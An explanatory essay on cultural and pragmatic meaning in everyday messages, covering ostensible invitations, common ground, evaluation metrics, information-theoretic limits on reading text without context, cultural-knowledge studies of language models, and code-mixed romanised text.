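# Cultural and Local Meaning in Everyday Messages: What Language Models Understand and What They Miss

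## What a reader brings to a short message

Most English speakers have sent or received the message "we must have lunch sometime". It literally proposes a meal, but between two acquaintances who have just run into each other it is usually a friendly goodbye, and neither of them makes plans to meet. Pragmatics, the branch of linguistics that studies how people use and understand language in particular circumstances, deals with this gap between the literal meaning of words and what a person means by them. The gap has practical consequences now that organisations pass people's everyday messages to large language models, programs that learn from very large collections of text to continue, classify and rewrite language. These programs receive the words of a message, which are only part of what a human reader uses to understand it.

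Suppose Dana and Tom, who once shared an office, meet by chance on a train. That evening Dana texts, "lovely to see you, we must have lunch sometime". Tom grew up with messages like this. He recognises the form of an invitation and notices that it names no day or place. He assumes that Dana knows how to arrange a lunch when she wants one, and that she expects him to notice the missing details. He also knows that people in his circle end a chance meeting with something warm. He concludes that Dana likes him and would not mind seeing him again. He writes back "yes, let's!" and neither of them expects to follow up.

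If Amara gets the same message instead of Tom, she also notices that it gives no date. But she comes from a community where people who mention a meal expect to share one, so she assumes the date will follow. Either she replies "Thursday?" and Dana has to invent a busy week, or she waits, hears nothing, and decides that Dana is unreliable. Amara's English is fine, but she isn't used to one group of English speakers' habit of mentioning a meal without planning to have it.

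*Ostensible Invitations* (Isaacs and Clark, 1990) explains what Tom's reading involves. The two Stanford psychologists collected 156 examples, most of which students reported from memory. In an ostensible invitation, the inviter pretends to invite, both people recognise the pretence and know that they both do, the other person plays along, and the real purpose stays unspoken. The inviter is also ambivalent. If Tom asked "do you really mean it?", Dana could not honestly answer yes or no, because she would have liked to have lunch if things were different. A sincere invitation normally leads a person to believe that the inviter wants them there and likes them. After an ostensible one, they can still believe that the inviter likes them, but not that the inviter wants them there.

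Isaacs and Clark compared 72 insincere invitations with 72 genuine ones. Where the situation had not already settled the arrangements, inviters left them vague in 11 of 16 insincere cases and 3 of 40 genuine ones. Hesitation, averted eyes, odd intonation and similar signs appeared in 61 percent of the insincere invitations and 1 percent of the genuine ones. After a refusal or some hesitation, 82 percent of the insincere inviters let the matter drop, compared with 26 percent of genuine inviters whose guest refused. These figures come from people's recollections, so they partly reflect how people think an insincere invitation should sound. In a text message, the reader can still see the vagueness but not the inviter's face or voice, and can't tell whether Dana would have insisted. CARLA's *Invitations*, a University of Minnesota teaching page, draws the same contrast for language learners,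 advising that a clear invitation names a time, a place and an activity, and often asks for a reply.

Wolfson's earlier *Invitations, compliments, and the competence of the native speaker* (1981) called vague invitations "ambiguous" and found that Americans reach most social commitments by negotiation. Isaacs and Clark object to the label, arguing that such an invitation may look ambiguous to an analyst, but in most cases the person who receives it has no doubt what it means. A model that reads other people's messages is usually in the same position as the analyst.

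### From the words to the meaning

The literal meaning of Dana's message, taking her words in their ordinary senses, is that she and Tom should eat lunch at some point. Her intended meaning is what she wanted Tom to understand, roughly "goodbye, I like you". Tom works out the intended meaning using a convention, a shared habit that gives a word, phrase or act its meaning in a community. He also uses context, the facts about the occasion that lie outside the message, such as who is writing to whom, what came before and what is going on. Amara had the context but didn't know the convention. A friend who glanced at Tom's phone might know the convention but would lack the context, and however good their English, they couldn't tell whether Dana and Tom had been trying to fix a date all week.

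The philosopher Paul Grice explained how people infer what nobody has said. He held that people in conversation expect each other to be truthful, informative, relevant and clear. When an answer seems to fall short, the listener looks for a further meaning that would make it cooperative, which Grice called an implicature. *Pragmatics in the Era of Large Language Models* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2025) repeats a textbook case in which Ann asks "Do you sell paste?" and Bill answers "I sell rubber cement". Ann infers that he doesn't sell paste, because a shopkeeper who had it would have told her. Tom reasons in much the same way about the missing date.

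J. L. Austin, another philosopher, drew attention to the things people do by speaking, such as promising, betting, apologising and inviting. The same sentence can perform different acts. "Can you open the window?" may be a question about ability or a request for air. A sentence can also perform two acts at once. Herbert Clark, who co-wrote the invitation study, gives the example of a diner saying "This soup needs salt", which can both state a fact about the soup and ask for the salt. Austin left what he called non-serious uses of language out of his theory. Isaacs and Clark complain that he and his successors therefore cannot account for a text like Dana's, which is neither a real invitation nor a lie.

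Clark's own contribution concerns what people must share for any of this to work. The usual term is common ground, which Grice brought into pragmatics in lectures he gave in 1967, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics*. It covers what people know, believe or assume together, and "together" needs care. If Dana and Tom each privately know the lunch convention, that is not enough, since Dana must also be able to count on Tom's knowing it. Clark (1996), in *Using Language*, adopts a definition from the philosopher David Lewis. A proposition *p* is common ground for a community if some basis *b* meets three conditions:

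1. every member has the information that *b* holds;
2. *b* indicates to every member that every member has that information;
3. *b* indicates to the members that *p*.

For Dana and Tom, *b* might be their years in an office where colleagues parted this way, and *p* the convention itself. A rival definition requires endless levels of knowledge (I know that you know that I know, and so on), which Clark rejects because no mind could hold them all. The Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science counts 30 separate propositions for two people and only four levels. A shared basis serves the same purpose without those levels. Its weakness is that each person can act only on a private belief about what the two of them share, so Dana may be wrong about Amara and will not find out until the reply arrives.

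### Two ways to get it wrong

In 1983 the linguist Jenny Thomas divided such misunderstandings into two kinds. In pragmalinguistic failure, a person misjudges the force of a phrase, meaning what people in the community normally use it to do. Tenzer, Abidi and Feuerriegel (2025), in *Designing LLMs for cultural sensitivity*, describe an American who asks a Japanese colleague whether a report will be ready by five. The colleague signals hesitation with words that translate as "It is possible", but the American takes them as a yes.

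In sociopragmatic failure, a person understands a phrase but misjudges what the situation socially requires. For example, an American who opens an e-mail to a Japanese colleague with a first name misjudges the relationship, and Tenzer and colleagues report that the recipient may take offence.

A model can misread a message because it misunderstands a phrase or the relationship between the people. It may record "It is possible" as agreement, a mistake that a better list of phrases might fix. It may also mark a blunt order between sisters as rude because the same order would be rude to a manager. A list of phrases wouldn't help there, since the wording is the same in both cases and only the obligations between the people differ.

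### Few words and an assumed history

Levinson (2024) argues in *The Dark Matter of Pragmatics* that people mean more than they say because speech is slower to produce than to understand. Typing with two thumbs presumably has the same effect. In the invented text "he did it again 🙃 cant even", the last sentence is unfinished, and with no punctuation or voice to go by, a reader can't tell whether the writer is laughing or crying. Ma and colleagues note that emoticons convey emotion and tone online, so the upside-down face should help a reader who knows whether this group uses it for amusement or despair.

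Clark distinguishes communal common ground, which people have because they belong to the same community, from personal common ground, which two people build through shared experiences. A reader needs the first to understand the emoji and the second to understand "he", "it" and "again". A stranger from the same street, with the same slang and the same phone, would still not know who "he" is.

Writers also overestimate what their readers know. Clark reports experiments by Susan Fussell and Robert Krauss in which Columbia University students estimated how many fellow students could name various public figures from their pictures. The estimates were very good overall, correlating at .95 with actual recognition. But the students who recognised General Alexander Haig, about half of the group, thought him much easier to identify than the other half did. Someone who leaves a name out of a text makes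 the same kind of estimate, and is biased towards leaving out too much.

People talking face to face clear up misunderstandings as they go. In one recorded exchange in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, Roger asks Nina whether she and her husband have a car. She checks ("Have a car?"), he confirms, and then she answers. A model that sorts a thousand messages overnight cannot ask the writers what they meant, and they wrote with another reader in mind.

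The same encyclopedia entry also argues that chatbots have no biography and belong to no cultural community, so "English speakers" is the only community they share with the people who write to them in English. This is a fair point about what people can take for granted when they talk to a chatbot, but it does not settle how much a model can learn about a community from text its members have written. Clark himself allows that outsiders know some things about a group, though he thinks they know only a fraction of what its members do. How large that fraction is for a language model is an empirical question.

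### Culture without borders

For someone reading a message, culture is the habits and conventions that people in a community learn and expect one another to know. Tenzer and colleagues define it similarly, as a group's learned habits, conventions and traditions. A nation can have a culture in this sense, but so can a neighbourhood or a chat group that has run for years. Clark lists thirteen bases on which people assume shared knowledge, including nationality, occupation, hobby, religion, age cohort and subculture. His example, Ann, is an English-speaking ophthalmologist from New Zealand, and each of these three memberships gives her knowledge that the other two do not. Word meanings also vary between groups, so a shopper and a botanist mean different things by "fruit".

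Nationality does carry some information, even among speakers of one language. In *Minding the Politeness Gap in Cross-cultural Communication*, Machino, Hofer and colleagues (2025) asked 23 people in Britain and 26 in the United States to rate the strength of descriptions with and without words like "quite" and "very". The British participants took "quite" as weaker than the Americans did, and "very" as stronger. When the researchers attributed the descriptions to a narrator, who had no reason to be polite, the difference over "very" disappeared but the difference over "quite" remained. This suggests that part of the gap comes from the literal meaning of "quite" rather than from politeness. However, these are averages over about two dozen people per country, and the other three modifiers in the experiment showed no reliable difference.

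Koch and Giunchiglia (2026), in *Plurification in/of language technology*, argue that culture changes over time and varies within any group, so researchers cannot measure it uniformly as a stable variable. If they are right, telling a model that a writer is British gives it only a weak clue. Telling it that the writer is a sixteen-year-old in Leeds texting her cousin gives it a better one, but the model still wouldn't know what the cousins did last weekend.

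### The jobs and the scores

Organisations use models to label the sentiment of messages as positive, negative or neutral, to triage them by urgency, and to moderate them by deciding whether they break a platform's rules. Models also summarise threads, translate messages and draft replies. A misreading does more harm in some of these tasks than in others. If a model took Dana's invitation at face value, its sentiment label of "positive" for her text would still be right. But a summary that read "Dana invited Tom to lunch" would mislead, and an automatic reply that proposed Thursday would embarrass them both.

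Researchers usually score a model by comparing its answers with those of annotators, people who label the same messages by hand. For example, a clinic might receive 200 messages and want to find those in which a patient asks for help, however indirectly.

| | Model flags the message | Model does not flag it | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Annotators see a request for help | 30 | 10 | 40 |
| Annotators see no request | 20 | 140 | 160 |
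| Total | 50 | 150 | 200 |

The model's labels match the annotators' on 170 of 200 messages, or 85 percent, but a model that never flagged anything would score 80 percent. Precision is the share of flagged messages that are real requests, which here is 30 of 50, or 0.60. Recall is the share of real requests that the model flagged, which is 30 of 40, or 0.75. The clinic should care more about recall, since the ten requests in the second column come from patients whom nobody calls back. Precision matters more for a platform that deletes whatever its model flags.

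F1 is the harmonic mean of precision and recall, 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall), which here is 0.67. Researchers often report weighted F1, which averages the F1 of each category, weighted by its size. The "no request" category has an F1 of 0.90 and makes up four fifths of the messages, so weighted F1 is 0.86. That figure alone doesn't show that the model missed a quarter of the requests.

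A detector's precision also depends on how common its target is. The vagueness cue from Isaacs and Clark could serve as a crude detector that labels an invitation ostensible whenever the inviter leaves the arrangements open. In their sample, it would have flagged 14 invitations, 11 of them correctly, for a precision of 0.79 and a recall of 0.69. But they deliberately collected ostensible invitations, which they say are rare in most situations. If only 50 in every 1,000 invitations were ostensible, precision would fall to about one third at the same error rates.

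All of these scores treat the annotators' labels as correct, but annotators disagree. Kappa measures how far two annotators agree beyond what chance would produce, with 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. If the rows and columns of the clinic table were two annotators' labels, the annotators would agree on 85 percent of the messages. One would see a request in 20 percent of them and the other in 25 percent, so labeling at random at those rates would still produce 65 percent agreement (0.20 × 0.25 + 0.80 × 0.75). Kappa is the agreement above chance divided by the maximum possible agreement above chance, which here is (0.85 − 0.65) ÷ (1 − 0.65), or about 0.57.

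## Missing context, missing knowledge and unused knowledge

Recall measures the share of relevant messages a model catches, but not why it misses the rest. In the clinic example, ten patients asked for help and the model flagged none of their messages. Suppose one of them wrote "it's the same as in March", when she had needed an urgent appointment, but the model received only today's message. This is missing context, because the input doesn't include the fact needed to interpret the message.

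Another patient wrote "I know the doctor is very busy". In his community, people ask for an appointment this way because asking outright sounds pushy. A model that never learned the convention files the message as a polite remark, which is a case of missing knowledge. A second model files it the same way, but describes the convention correctly when a nurse asks how people in that community request an appointment. This is a case of unused knowledge, where "knowledge" means only that the model can state the convention when asked.

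These three problems have different remedies. The clinic can fix missing context by giving the model the earlier messages, but not by switching to a better model. Missing knowledge requires examples from the community or a note explaining the convention. If the model has the knowledge but doesn't use it, adding a line to the prompt may be enough.

To find the cause of a misreading, the clinic could first show an insider exactly what the model received. If the insider can't tell what the patient wanted either, context is missing, and both the insider and the model should do better once they see the earlier messages. If the insider understands at once, staff can ask the model about the convention without showing it the message. If the model answers wrongly, that suggests missing knowledge, and explaining the convention should correct the reading. If it answers correctly, that suggests unused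 knowledge, and naming the patient's community or telling the model to consider it first may be enough.

These tests can mislead. A model that answers wrongly in English may answer correctly in another language or when the question is worded differently. A correct answer doesn't show that the model knows about this community if it gives the same answer for every community. Some models also answer wrongly even when given the context, the convention and an instruction to use both. Hershcovich, Conroy and Bjerring-Hansen (2026), in *From annotation to reasoning*, propose a similar comparison for literary texts, giving a model the passage alone, the full text, or the passage with retrieved sources. They would also check whether the model overlooks relevant material or uses a source from the wrong period or culture.

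### A ceiling on reading the text alone

Cheng and Cotterell (2026), in *A Formal Limitation on Learning Human Language from Textual Corpora*, worked out how much can be lost when context is missing. In their model of communication, a person in a context C (everything outside the current utterance) intends a meaning M and produces an utterance U. C, M and U are random variables, so they describe all the occasions on which people in a community communicate, each with some probability.

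The letter H stands for entropy, a measure of uncertainty in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. H(M | U) is the uncertainty about the meaning that remains for someone who knows only the utterance. H(M | U, C) is what remains for someone who knows the context as well. I(M; C | U), the conditional mutual information, is the amount by which the context reduces the uncertainty beyond what the utterance already did. It follows that

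H(M | U) = H(M | U, C) + I(M; C | U)

The first term on the right is the ambiguity that even a fully informed reader would face. Cheng and Cotterell assume it is generally small, because people usually understand each other. If so, most of the uncertainty for a reader who has only the text comes from the second term, and context would remove it.

Suppose Ruth texts her neighbour Joy, "are you home?" From long experience of such messages, someone who sees only these words gives a 50 percent chance that Ruth means "did you get back safely?", 30 percent that she means "can I come round?" and 20 percent that she means "can you take in a parcel for me?" Entropy is the sum of −*p* log₂ *p* over the possible meanings:

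0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.74 + 0.2 × 2.32 ≈ 1.49 bits

The best strategy is always to guess "did you get back safely?", which is right 50 percent of the time. Cheng and Cotterell's bound comes from Fano's inequality, a standard result that turns an amount of uncertainty into a ceiling on accuracy. Let *p* be the probability that the guess is right, and |M| the number of possible meanings. Someone who knows the guess and wants the true meaning must first learn whether the guess was right. That takes at most H₂(*p*) bits, where H₂(*p*) is the entropy of a yes-or-no question whose answer is yes with probability *p*. If the guess was wrong, they must still find the true meaning among the other |M| − 1, which takes at most log₂(|M| − 1) bits. The total uncertainty can't be greater than these two amounts together, with the second weighted by how often the guess is wrong:

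H(M | U) ≤ H₂(*p*) + (1 − *p*) log₂(|M| − 1)

A language model guesses from its internal representation of the message rather than from the message itself. But it computes that representation from the message, so the representation can't contain any more information about the meaning, and the inequality still holds. Rearranging it gives the bound:

*p* ≤ 1 − [H(M | U) − H₂(*p*)] ÷ log₂(|M| − 1)

Since *p* appears on both sides, the ceiling is the largest *p* that satisfies the inequality, which a computer can find by trial. For Ruth's message, log₂(3 − 1) is 1 and the ceiling is about 51.4 percent. This is slightly above the 50 percent that a reader can achieve, because Fano's inequality allows for the case in which the wrong answers are equally likely. If the other two meanings had a probability of 25 percent each, the uncertainty would be 1.5 bits and the ceiling exactly 50 percent.

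Suppose the reader also sees the previous message in the chat. Half the time, that message is from Joy, saying she has caught the last bus, and half the time it is something else. The probabilities in this table are invented, but they average to the original 50, 30 and 20.

| Previous message | How often | Back safely? | Come round? | Take in a parcel? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joy: "leaving now, got the last bus" | 50% | 90% | 10% | 0% |
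| Anything else | 50% | 10% | 50% | 40% |

After the message about the bus, the uncertainty is 0.47 bits, and after anything else it is 1.36 bits. The average, H(M | U, C), is 0.915 bits, so the previous message removes 0.570 of the original 1.485 bits. This reduction is I(M; C | U). The best guess is now right 70 percent of the time, and the ceiling rises to about 80 percent. After the message about the bus, the reader still guesses "did you get back safely?", so the improvement comes entirely from the other occasions, when the reader switches to "can I come round?" and is right 50 percent of the time instead of 10. If the previous message always settled the meaning, the remaining uncertainty would be zero and the ceiling would be 100 percent.

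The 51.4 percent ceiling applies to any system that receives only "are you home?", even a perfect learner with unlimited training text. It doesn't apply to a model that also receives the chat, because Cheng and Cotterell's definition of context includes earlier messages. An organisation that has the whole thread on file but feeds messages to a model one at a time is needlessly accepting the lower ceiling.

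Cheng and Cotterell also assume that the writer and the reader share context, though they acknowledge that people often don't. Ruth may be asking because she noticed a light on next door, and if Joy doesn't know that, she could misread the message too. A clinic or platform shares even less context with the people who write to it. The model of communication also covers only a single message, so it doesn't allow for Joy writing back to ask why.

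The bound describes a reader who knows all the probabilities, meaning one who has learned every convention and applies it. A real model can fall well below the bound because it lacks knowledge or doesn't use it. The writer's identity is also context, so a model may know what "we must have lunch sometime" means in both Dana's and Amara's communities and still have no way to tell which of them wrote it.

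Cheng and Cotterell checked the bound on artificial languages with ten meanings, ten contexts and fifteen symbols. Ten of the symbols always had the same meaning, and the other five had no particular meaning without context. The researchers made six such languages by varying how often each kind of symbol occurred. A small neural network that saw only the symbols never beat the bound. Since the bound is a theorem and can't be beaten, this is mainly a check on the calculations.

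Cheng and Cotterell's test on Mandarin better shows what models extract from real sentences. Mandarin speakers often drop a pronoun that the listener can supply, so "have chewing gum?" can mean "do you have chewing gum?" The test used a sample from 904,996 lines of television subtitles with one pronoun each, which the speaker had dropped in 20.3 percent of them. Cheng and Cotterell trained small classifiers to identify which of twelve pronouns was meant, using the internal activations of six models with 2 to 14 billion parameters. A simple rule that copies the pronoun if it is there and otherwise guesses "I" was right on 85 percent of lines. The classifiers did little better, and the ceiling was 93 or 94 percent (the paper gives both figures).

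The rule gets most of its score from the four fifths of lines that contain the pronoun. The ceiling also seems to be based on only 13 possible forms, the twelve pronouns or none, so it ignores any clues in the rest of the line. Still, those other words did little to help six models trained on enormous amounts of text identify who the speaker meant.

Cheng and Cotterell derived a second version of the bound for meanings that vary continuously, such as colours. They tested it on 38,975 rounds of a game in which one player describes a colour chip and the other picks it from three that both can see. They kept only the rounds in which the second player chose correctly, so a phrase like "darkish red" had been enough for someone looking at the chips. For a reader who could not see the chips, they put the ceiling on locating the colour within a fixed tolerance at 70 percent, and every model stayed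 below it. Larger models might come closer to these ceilings.

### Knowledge that needs a cue

Most pumpkins in Japan are green. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (Veselovsky, Argın et al., 2025) reports that GPT-4o answered "orange" when asked in Japanese what colour pumpkins are, but "green" when asked about pumpkins in Japan. The paper calls the difference between answers with and without an explicit cultural cue the explicit–implicit localization gap.

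To measure it, they gave seven models questions with two possible answers, one American and one local to another country. They asked each question in two ways, for example in English beginning with "I live in Turkey", and in Turkish with no country named. The models usually scored more than 10 percentage points higher when the question named the country, and Aya-8B, a model built for many languages, scored 68 points higher for Bengali. Larger models had smaller gaps. The gap was 35 points for the 9-billion-parameter version of Gemma 2 and 22 for the 27-billion version. Putting a single word from the culture before the question, such as a local dish or currency, sharply reduced the gap in every model.

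Part of this gap arguably comes from missing context. A person who writes in Turkish may live in Berlin, and a question about common names "here" has no right answer unless the user gives a location. GPT-4o refused to answer 64 percent of the questions about cities when the prompt didn't include a location, which seems sensible.

Veselovsky and colleagues have better evidence for unused knowledge from inside a model. They recorded the activations of Gemma 2 9B with and without the country cue, averaged the difference, and added it to the activations while the model answered questions that had no cue. A difference computed only from questions about first names raised the share of local answers about cities from 43 to 67 percent. Questions about first names can't have supplied facts about cities, so the model must already have had them. A related method produced a similar improvement when the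 options came from several cultures, which suggests that the effect wasn't just a push away from the American answer included in every original question.

Naming the country in the prompt made the models' short stories more alike, and a model judge rated them as more stereotyped. A clinic that adds "this patient is Turkish" to every prompt may therefore get replies suited to the model's idea of a typical Turkish patient rather than to the person who wrote.

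Miao, Zhu and Shwartz (2026), in *LLMs Infer Cultural Context but Fail to Apply It When Responding*, separated the steps more cleanly by using units of measurement, since each country has a correct choice. In one conversation, the user mentions buying a thermometer from the French shop Fnac and later asks what temperature a picture shows, so the answer should be in degrees Celsius. Models correctly named the user's country about 80 percent of the time with one such cue and almost always with two, but their choice of units improved much more slowly as cues were added. When the researchers told the models to work out the user's background before answering, the best reasoning models chose units at least as accurately as they had identified countries.

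Different models failed for different reasons. Llama 3.2 often used the wrong units even when the user had stated the country, so it seems not to have linked countries to units. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite had both the user's country and the units used there, and combined them once the prompt told it to. The smaller Qwen and Gemma models still had a substantial gap even with that instruction, which suggests that they had trouble with the reasoning itself.

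Something similar happens in translation. *Culture-Aware Machine Translation in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a model that picked the correct explanation of a culture-specific expression from a list of options and then mistranslated it. Several models translated such expressions better when they first listed and explained them. (A correct translation isn't always enough, since a model can translate a message from a Nairobi chat group accurately and still misjudge its tone.)

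Prompts of this kind seem to help less when the convention isn't a fixed fact like the use of Celsius. In *CCBENCH* (2026), simulated users asked health questions and revealed their cultural norms only indirectly, through what they mentioned and how they wrote. Models were good at leaving out a practice the user seemed to avoid, but they rarely followed one the user seemed to observe. Prompting them to reason about culture brought only limited gains. Such indirect evidence is much closer to what a real patient's message contains than a sentence beginning "I live in".

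Models may also not use well-known cultural references by default. *Calibrated Ambiguity in Multimodal Language Models* (2026) compares how people and models write clues for pictures. People often used references familiar throughout the English-speaking world, while models mostly described the picture, even when the prompt invited allusions. These references were almost certainly in the models' training data. But this was a writing task, and a model that doesn't make allusions may still recognise them.

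### Everyday norms in ninety societies

*Large language models underestimate and partly misrepresent cultural variation in everyday norms* (Eriksson, Vartanova and Strimling, 2026) gives reasons to doubt that models already know most conventions and need only a hint. The researchers compared four models with a survey published in *Everyday norms have become more permissive over time and vary across cultures* (2025). In the survey, 25,422 people in 90 societies rated how appropriate 15 everyday behaviours are in 10 situations, such as arguing at a party, on a scale from −2.5 to +2.5. The researchers asked each model to estimate the average rating that people from a named society would give each of the 150 scenarios.

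Their main measure is compression, the spread of the model's estimates across societies divided by the spread of the survey averages. If three societies rated arguing at a party at −1, 0 and 1 and a model estimated −0.4, 0 and 0.4, its compression would be 0.4. The researchers calculated compression for each scenario, using standard deviations to measure spread, and averaged the results. They also measured how well the models' estimates correlated with the survey across societies, which shows whether a model gives higher estimates for societies that are more accepting of a behaviour.

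| Model | Compression (1 = full spread) | Correlation across societies | Missing spread restored by local-language prompts | Average share of respondents the model beat |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.27 | 23% | 55% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.43 | 0.24 | 53% | 46% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.47 | 0.23 | 69% | 82% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.47 | 0.33 | 22% | 58% |

The models estimated differences between societies at less than half their measured size. Correcting for sampling noise in the survey raises the ratios of estimated to measured differences only to between 0.47 and 0.54. Within each society, the models spread their ratings across scenarios more widely than the respondents did, so they weren't simply avoiding large numbers.

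Accuracy depended heavily on the behaviour. For GPT-5, the correlation across societies averaged 0.62 for kissing and 0.58 for flirting, but only 0.11 for reading a newspaper and 0.07 for talking. Respondents' objections to kissing and flirting were often about vulgarity, and Eriksson and colleagues suggest that people may discuss such differences more explicitly in writing. If they are right, models will probably also have trouble interpreting everyday messages. How people in a community turn down an offer or end a chat is an ordinary matter, like talking, and insiders have little reason to write it down.

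The researchers then repeated part of the test in local languages, for 16 societies and 30 scenarios. Language can act as a cue, as when prompts in Persian help models with Persian ritual politeness. In this test, using local languages restored between 22 and 69 percent of the missing spread. But the extra spread is useful only if it matches real differences between societies. Claude Opus 4.6's compression figure doubled from 0.41 to 0.82, while its correlation with the survey rose only from 0.24 to 0.29. In a further test with Brazil, China, Germany and Turkey, the extra spread matched the real differences better in two models but not in the other two.

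Algeria and Saudi Arabia are a particularly clear comparison because respondents in both countries answered the same Arabic questionnaire. No model reproduced the difference between the two countries' answers, in English or in Arabic. If the models had learned this difference and needed only a prompt in the right language to express it, they should have reproduced it in Arabic.

Eriksson and colleagues say their results can't show whether the models lack information about particular societies or whether the prompts fail to draw it out or turn it into accurate numbers. Prompting in a local language is an imperfect test of what a model knows, since *Do You Know About My Nation?* (2025) found that some older models knew a good deal about China and India but performed poorly in Chinese and Hindi. Dillion, Liu and colleagues (2026) report that simple changes in prompting bring models' answers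 closer to human judgments, including survey answers from 32 countries, so some of the shortfall may come from how researchers prompt the models.

The survey is limited by its convenience samples, in which about 70 percent of respondents were students. But when Eriksson and colleagues asked GPT-5 about university students specifically, the correlation between its answers and the students' ratings rose only from 0.28 to 0.30. A mismatch between the people in the prompt and the people surveyed therefore explains little of the error.

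Tests based on national averages can also miss differences between neighbourhoods or chat groups. *AI as Respondent* (2026) gave models the profiles of real survey respondents and asked them to rate descriptions of families. It found that the models understated differences between subgroups too.

### Better than most people, and still too uniform

The same three researchers, with Simon Karlsson, had earlier found that models predict American norms very well. *AI Models Exceed Individual Human Accuracy in Predicting Everyday Social Norms* (Strimling, Karlsson and colleagues, 2025) used ratings that 555 Americans gave to 555 scenarios, such as laughing at a job interview, on a scale from 0 to 9. GPT-4.5's estimates were closer to the average rating than any participant's ratings were. When the researchers rounded the models' estimates to whole numbers, like the participants' ratings, Gemini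 2.5 Pro beat 98.7 percent of participants, GPT-5 97.8 percent and Claude Sonnet 4 96.0 percent.

The comparison favoured the models because the researchers asked them to estimate the average rating, but asked each participant for a personal one. Someone who dislikes dogs in bars might still know that most people don't mind them. A follow-up, *Large language models outperform humans at estimating society's everyday norms* (2026), addressed this by asking 320 people to estimate American norms too. The models still clearly outperformed the average person.

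A model can succeed here and still fail across societies because the two tests measure different things. Suppose people in one society rate laughing at a party at 2.0 and arguing at a funeral at −2.0, and people in another rate them at 1.6 and −2.2. A model that answers 1.8 and −2.1 for both societies is never wrong by more than 0.2. It does very well within each society, but its compression is zero because it predicts no difference between them.

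The real data from 90 societies show a similar pattern. The models' estimates correlated with the survey at 0.83 to 0.87 across scenarios within a society, but only at 0.23 to 0.33 across societies for a given scenario. *How we Mapped the Unwritten Rules of Human Behavior Across 90 Societies*, the researchers' own account of the survey, reports that people across cultures mostly agree about which behaviours are appropriate, with subtle variations. A model can therefore make mostly accurate estimates by learning what nearly everyone thinks, but it misses the subtle variations between societies.

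The advantage over individuals also shrinks outside the United States. Across the 90 societies, the models were closer to the local average than 46 to 82 percent of respondents, depending on the model (last column of the table). These figures are averages, and results varied widely between societies. Gemini 3.1 Pro beat 99 percent of respondents in its best society and 4 percent in its worst. The scenarios and most of the models differ from those in the American study, so the figures aren't strictly comparable, but a model's high score for Americans is a poor guide to how it will do elsewhere.

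American participants rated reading in church at about 6.5 out of 9, and three of the four models rated it much lower. Strimling and colleagues suspect that the models interpreted "reading" as reading privately during a service, while the participants thought of hymns and scripture. If so, the models misinterpreted what the phrase refers to in church, though their general knowledge of how to behave there may have been fine. A model could misread a message in the same way.

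Different models also tended to make the same errors, with correlations from 0.29 to 0.60, and the follow-up found that averaging several models' estimates helped little. People made larger errors individually, but each made different ones, so combining human and model estimates worked better than using either alone. If the same is true of messages, a clinic unsure about "I know the doctor is very busy" would learn more by asking one insider than by asking a second model.

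## Mixed languages and romanised spelling

A model has to recognise the words of a message before it can apply any convention to them. Suppose an expectant mother in India texts a clinic "bachcha move nahi kar raha", meaning "the baby isn't moving". *Auditable Emergency Triage for Maternal and Newborn Care in India* (Jagga, Dalmia and colleagues, 2026) lists this phrase among the ways patients report the symptom. The message is code-mixed, which means it uses two or more languages. The grammar and most of the words are Hindi, but "move" is English. The message is also romanised, which means she typed the Hindi in Latin letters instead of its own script.

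Language mixing and romanised spelling can occur separately. "Meeru ela unnaru" ("how are you?") is romanised Telugu with no English in it. In South Africa, a user of the national maternal health service MomConnect wrote "why ningaphenduli if umuntu ebuza something", asking in English and isiZulu why nobody answers when a person asks something. People normally write isiZulu in Latin letters, so nothing in her message is romanised. Nairobi chats that mix English, Swahili and Sheng, a changing urban slang, aren't romanised either. In *Prevalence of code mixing in semi-formal patient communication in low resource languages*, Obrocka, Gqaza and colleagues (2019) estimated that about 10 percent of 182,000 MomConnect questions were code-mixed.

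South Asian languages have no common standard for spelling in Latin letters, as *Processing South Asian Languages Written in the Latin Script* (2020) explains, so variant romanised spellings are not misspellings. They are not dialects either, because a dialect is a variety of a language with its own words, grammar and pronunciation, and people can write it in any script. According to *Low-Resource Transliteration for Roman-Urdu and Urdu Using Transformer-Based Models* (2025), Urdu speakers type their word for "what" as "kia", "kya" or "keeya". The word lists for eleven languages used in *Improving Informally Romanized Language Identification* (Benton, Gutkin and colleagues, 2025) have an average of 2.8 spellings per word.

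These categories overlap, since people often spell by ear. *Automatic Normalization of Word Variations in Code-Mixed Social Media Text* (2018) attributes some variant spellings to the writer's accent or dialect, and stretched words like "noooo" to emphasis. Standardising these spellings would remove clues about who is writing and how they feel.

### How spelling changes what a model receives

Before a language model receives a message, a program called a tokeniser cuts it into tokens, which are words and fragments from a fixed list. Developers usually build the list from a large sample of text, so that common words get their own token and the tokeniser splits rare ones into fragments. The model has learned a set of numbers for each token, and it starts from these numbers to work out the meaning. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one tokeniser has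 a token for "doctor" but cuts the typing error "doctro" into "doc" and "tro". In the text a model learns from, "doctor" will often have appeared near "hospital", and "tro" hardly ever.

A language model may split each spelling of a romanised Hindi word into different fragments, and some spellings look like English words. "Main" can be the Hindi for "I", and "band" can mean "closed".

Altıntaş and colleagues trained 14 small models that differed only in their tokenisers and gave them 40 easy multiple-choice questions in five languages, along with versions that native speakers had altered. In Farsi, the models lost an average of 8 percent of their accuracy when the questions mixed in another language, 30 percent when they used a regional dialect, and 55 percent when they were written in Latin letters. With Latin letters, accuracy fell from about 78 percent to about 35 percent, when guessing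 would give 25 percent. In English, Italian and Turkish, the models lost between 9 and 22 percent of their accuracy when the questions contained ordinary misspellings.

Fragments are probably only part of the reason. One of the 14 models reads text byte by byte, so it has no whole-word tokens to lose. It handled ordinary misspellings better than most, but it lost 61 percent of its accuracy on romanised Farsi, a larger loss than average. The models had probably seen very little romanised Farsi in training, which may explain much of the loss.

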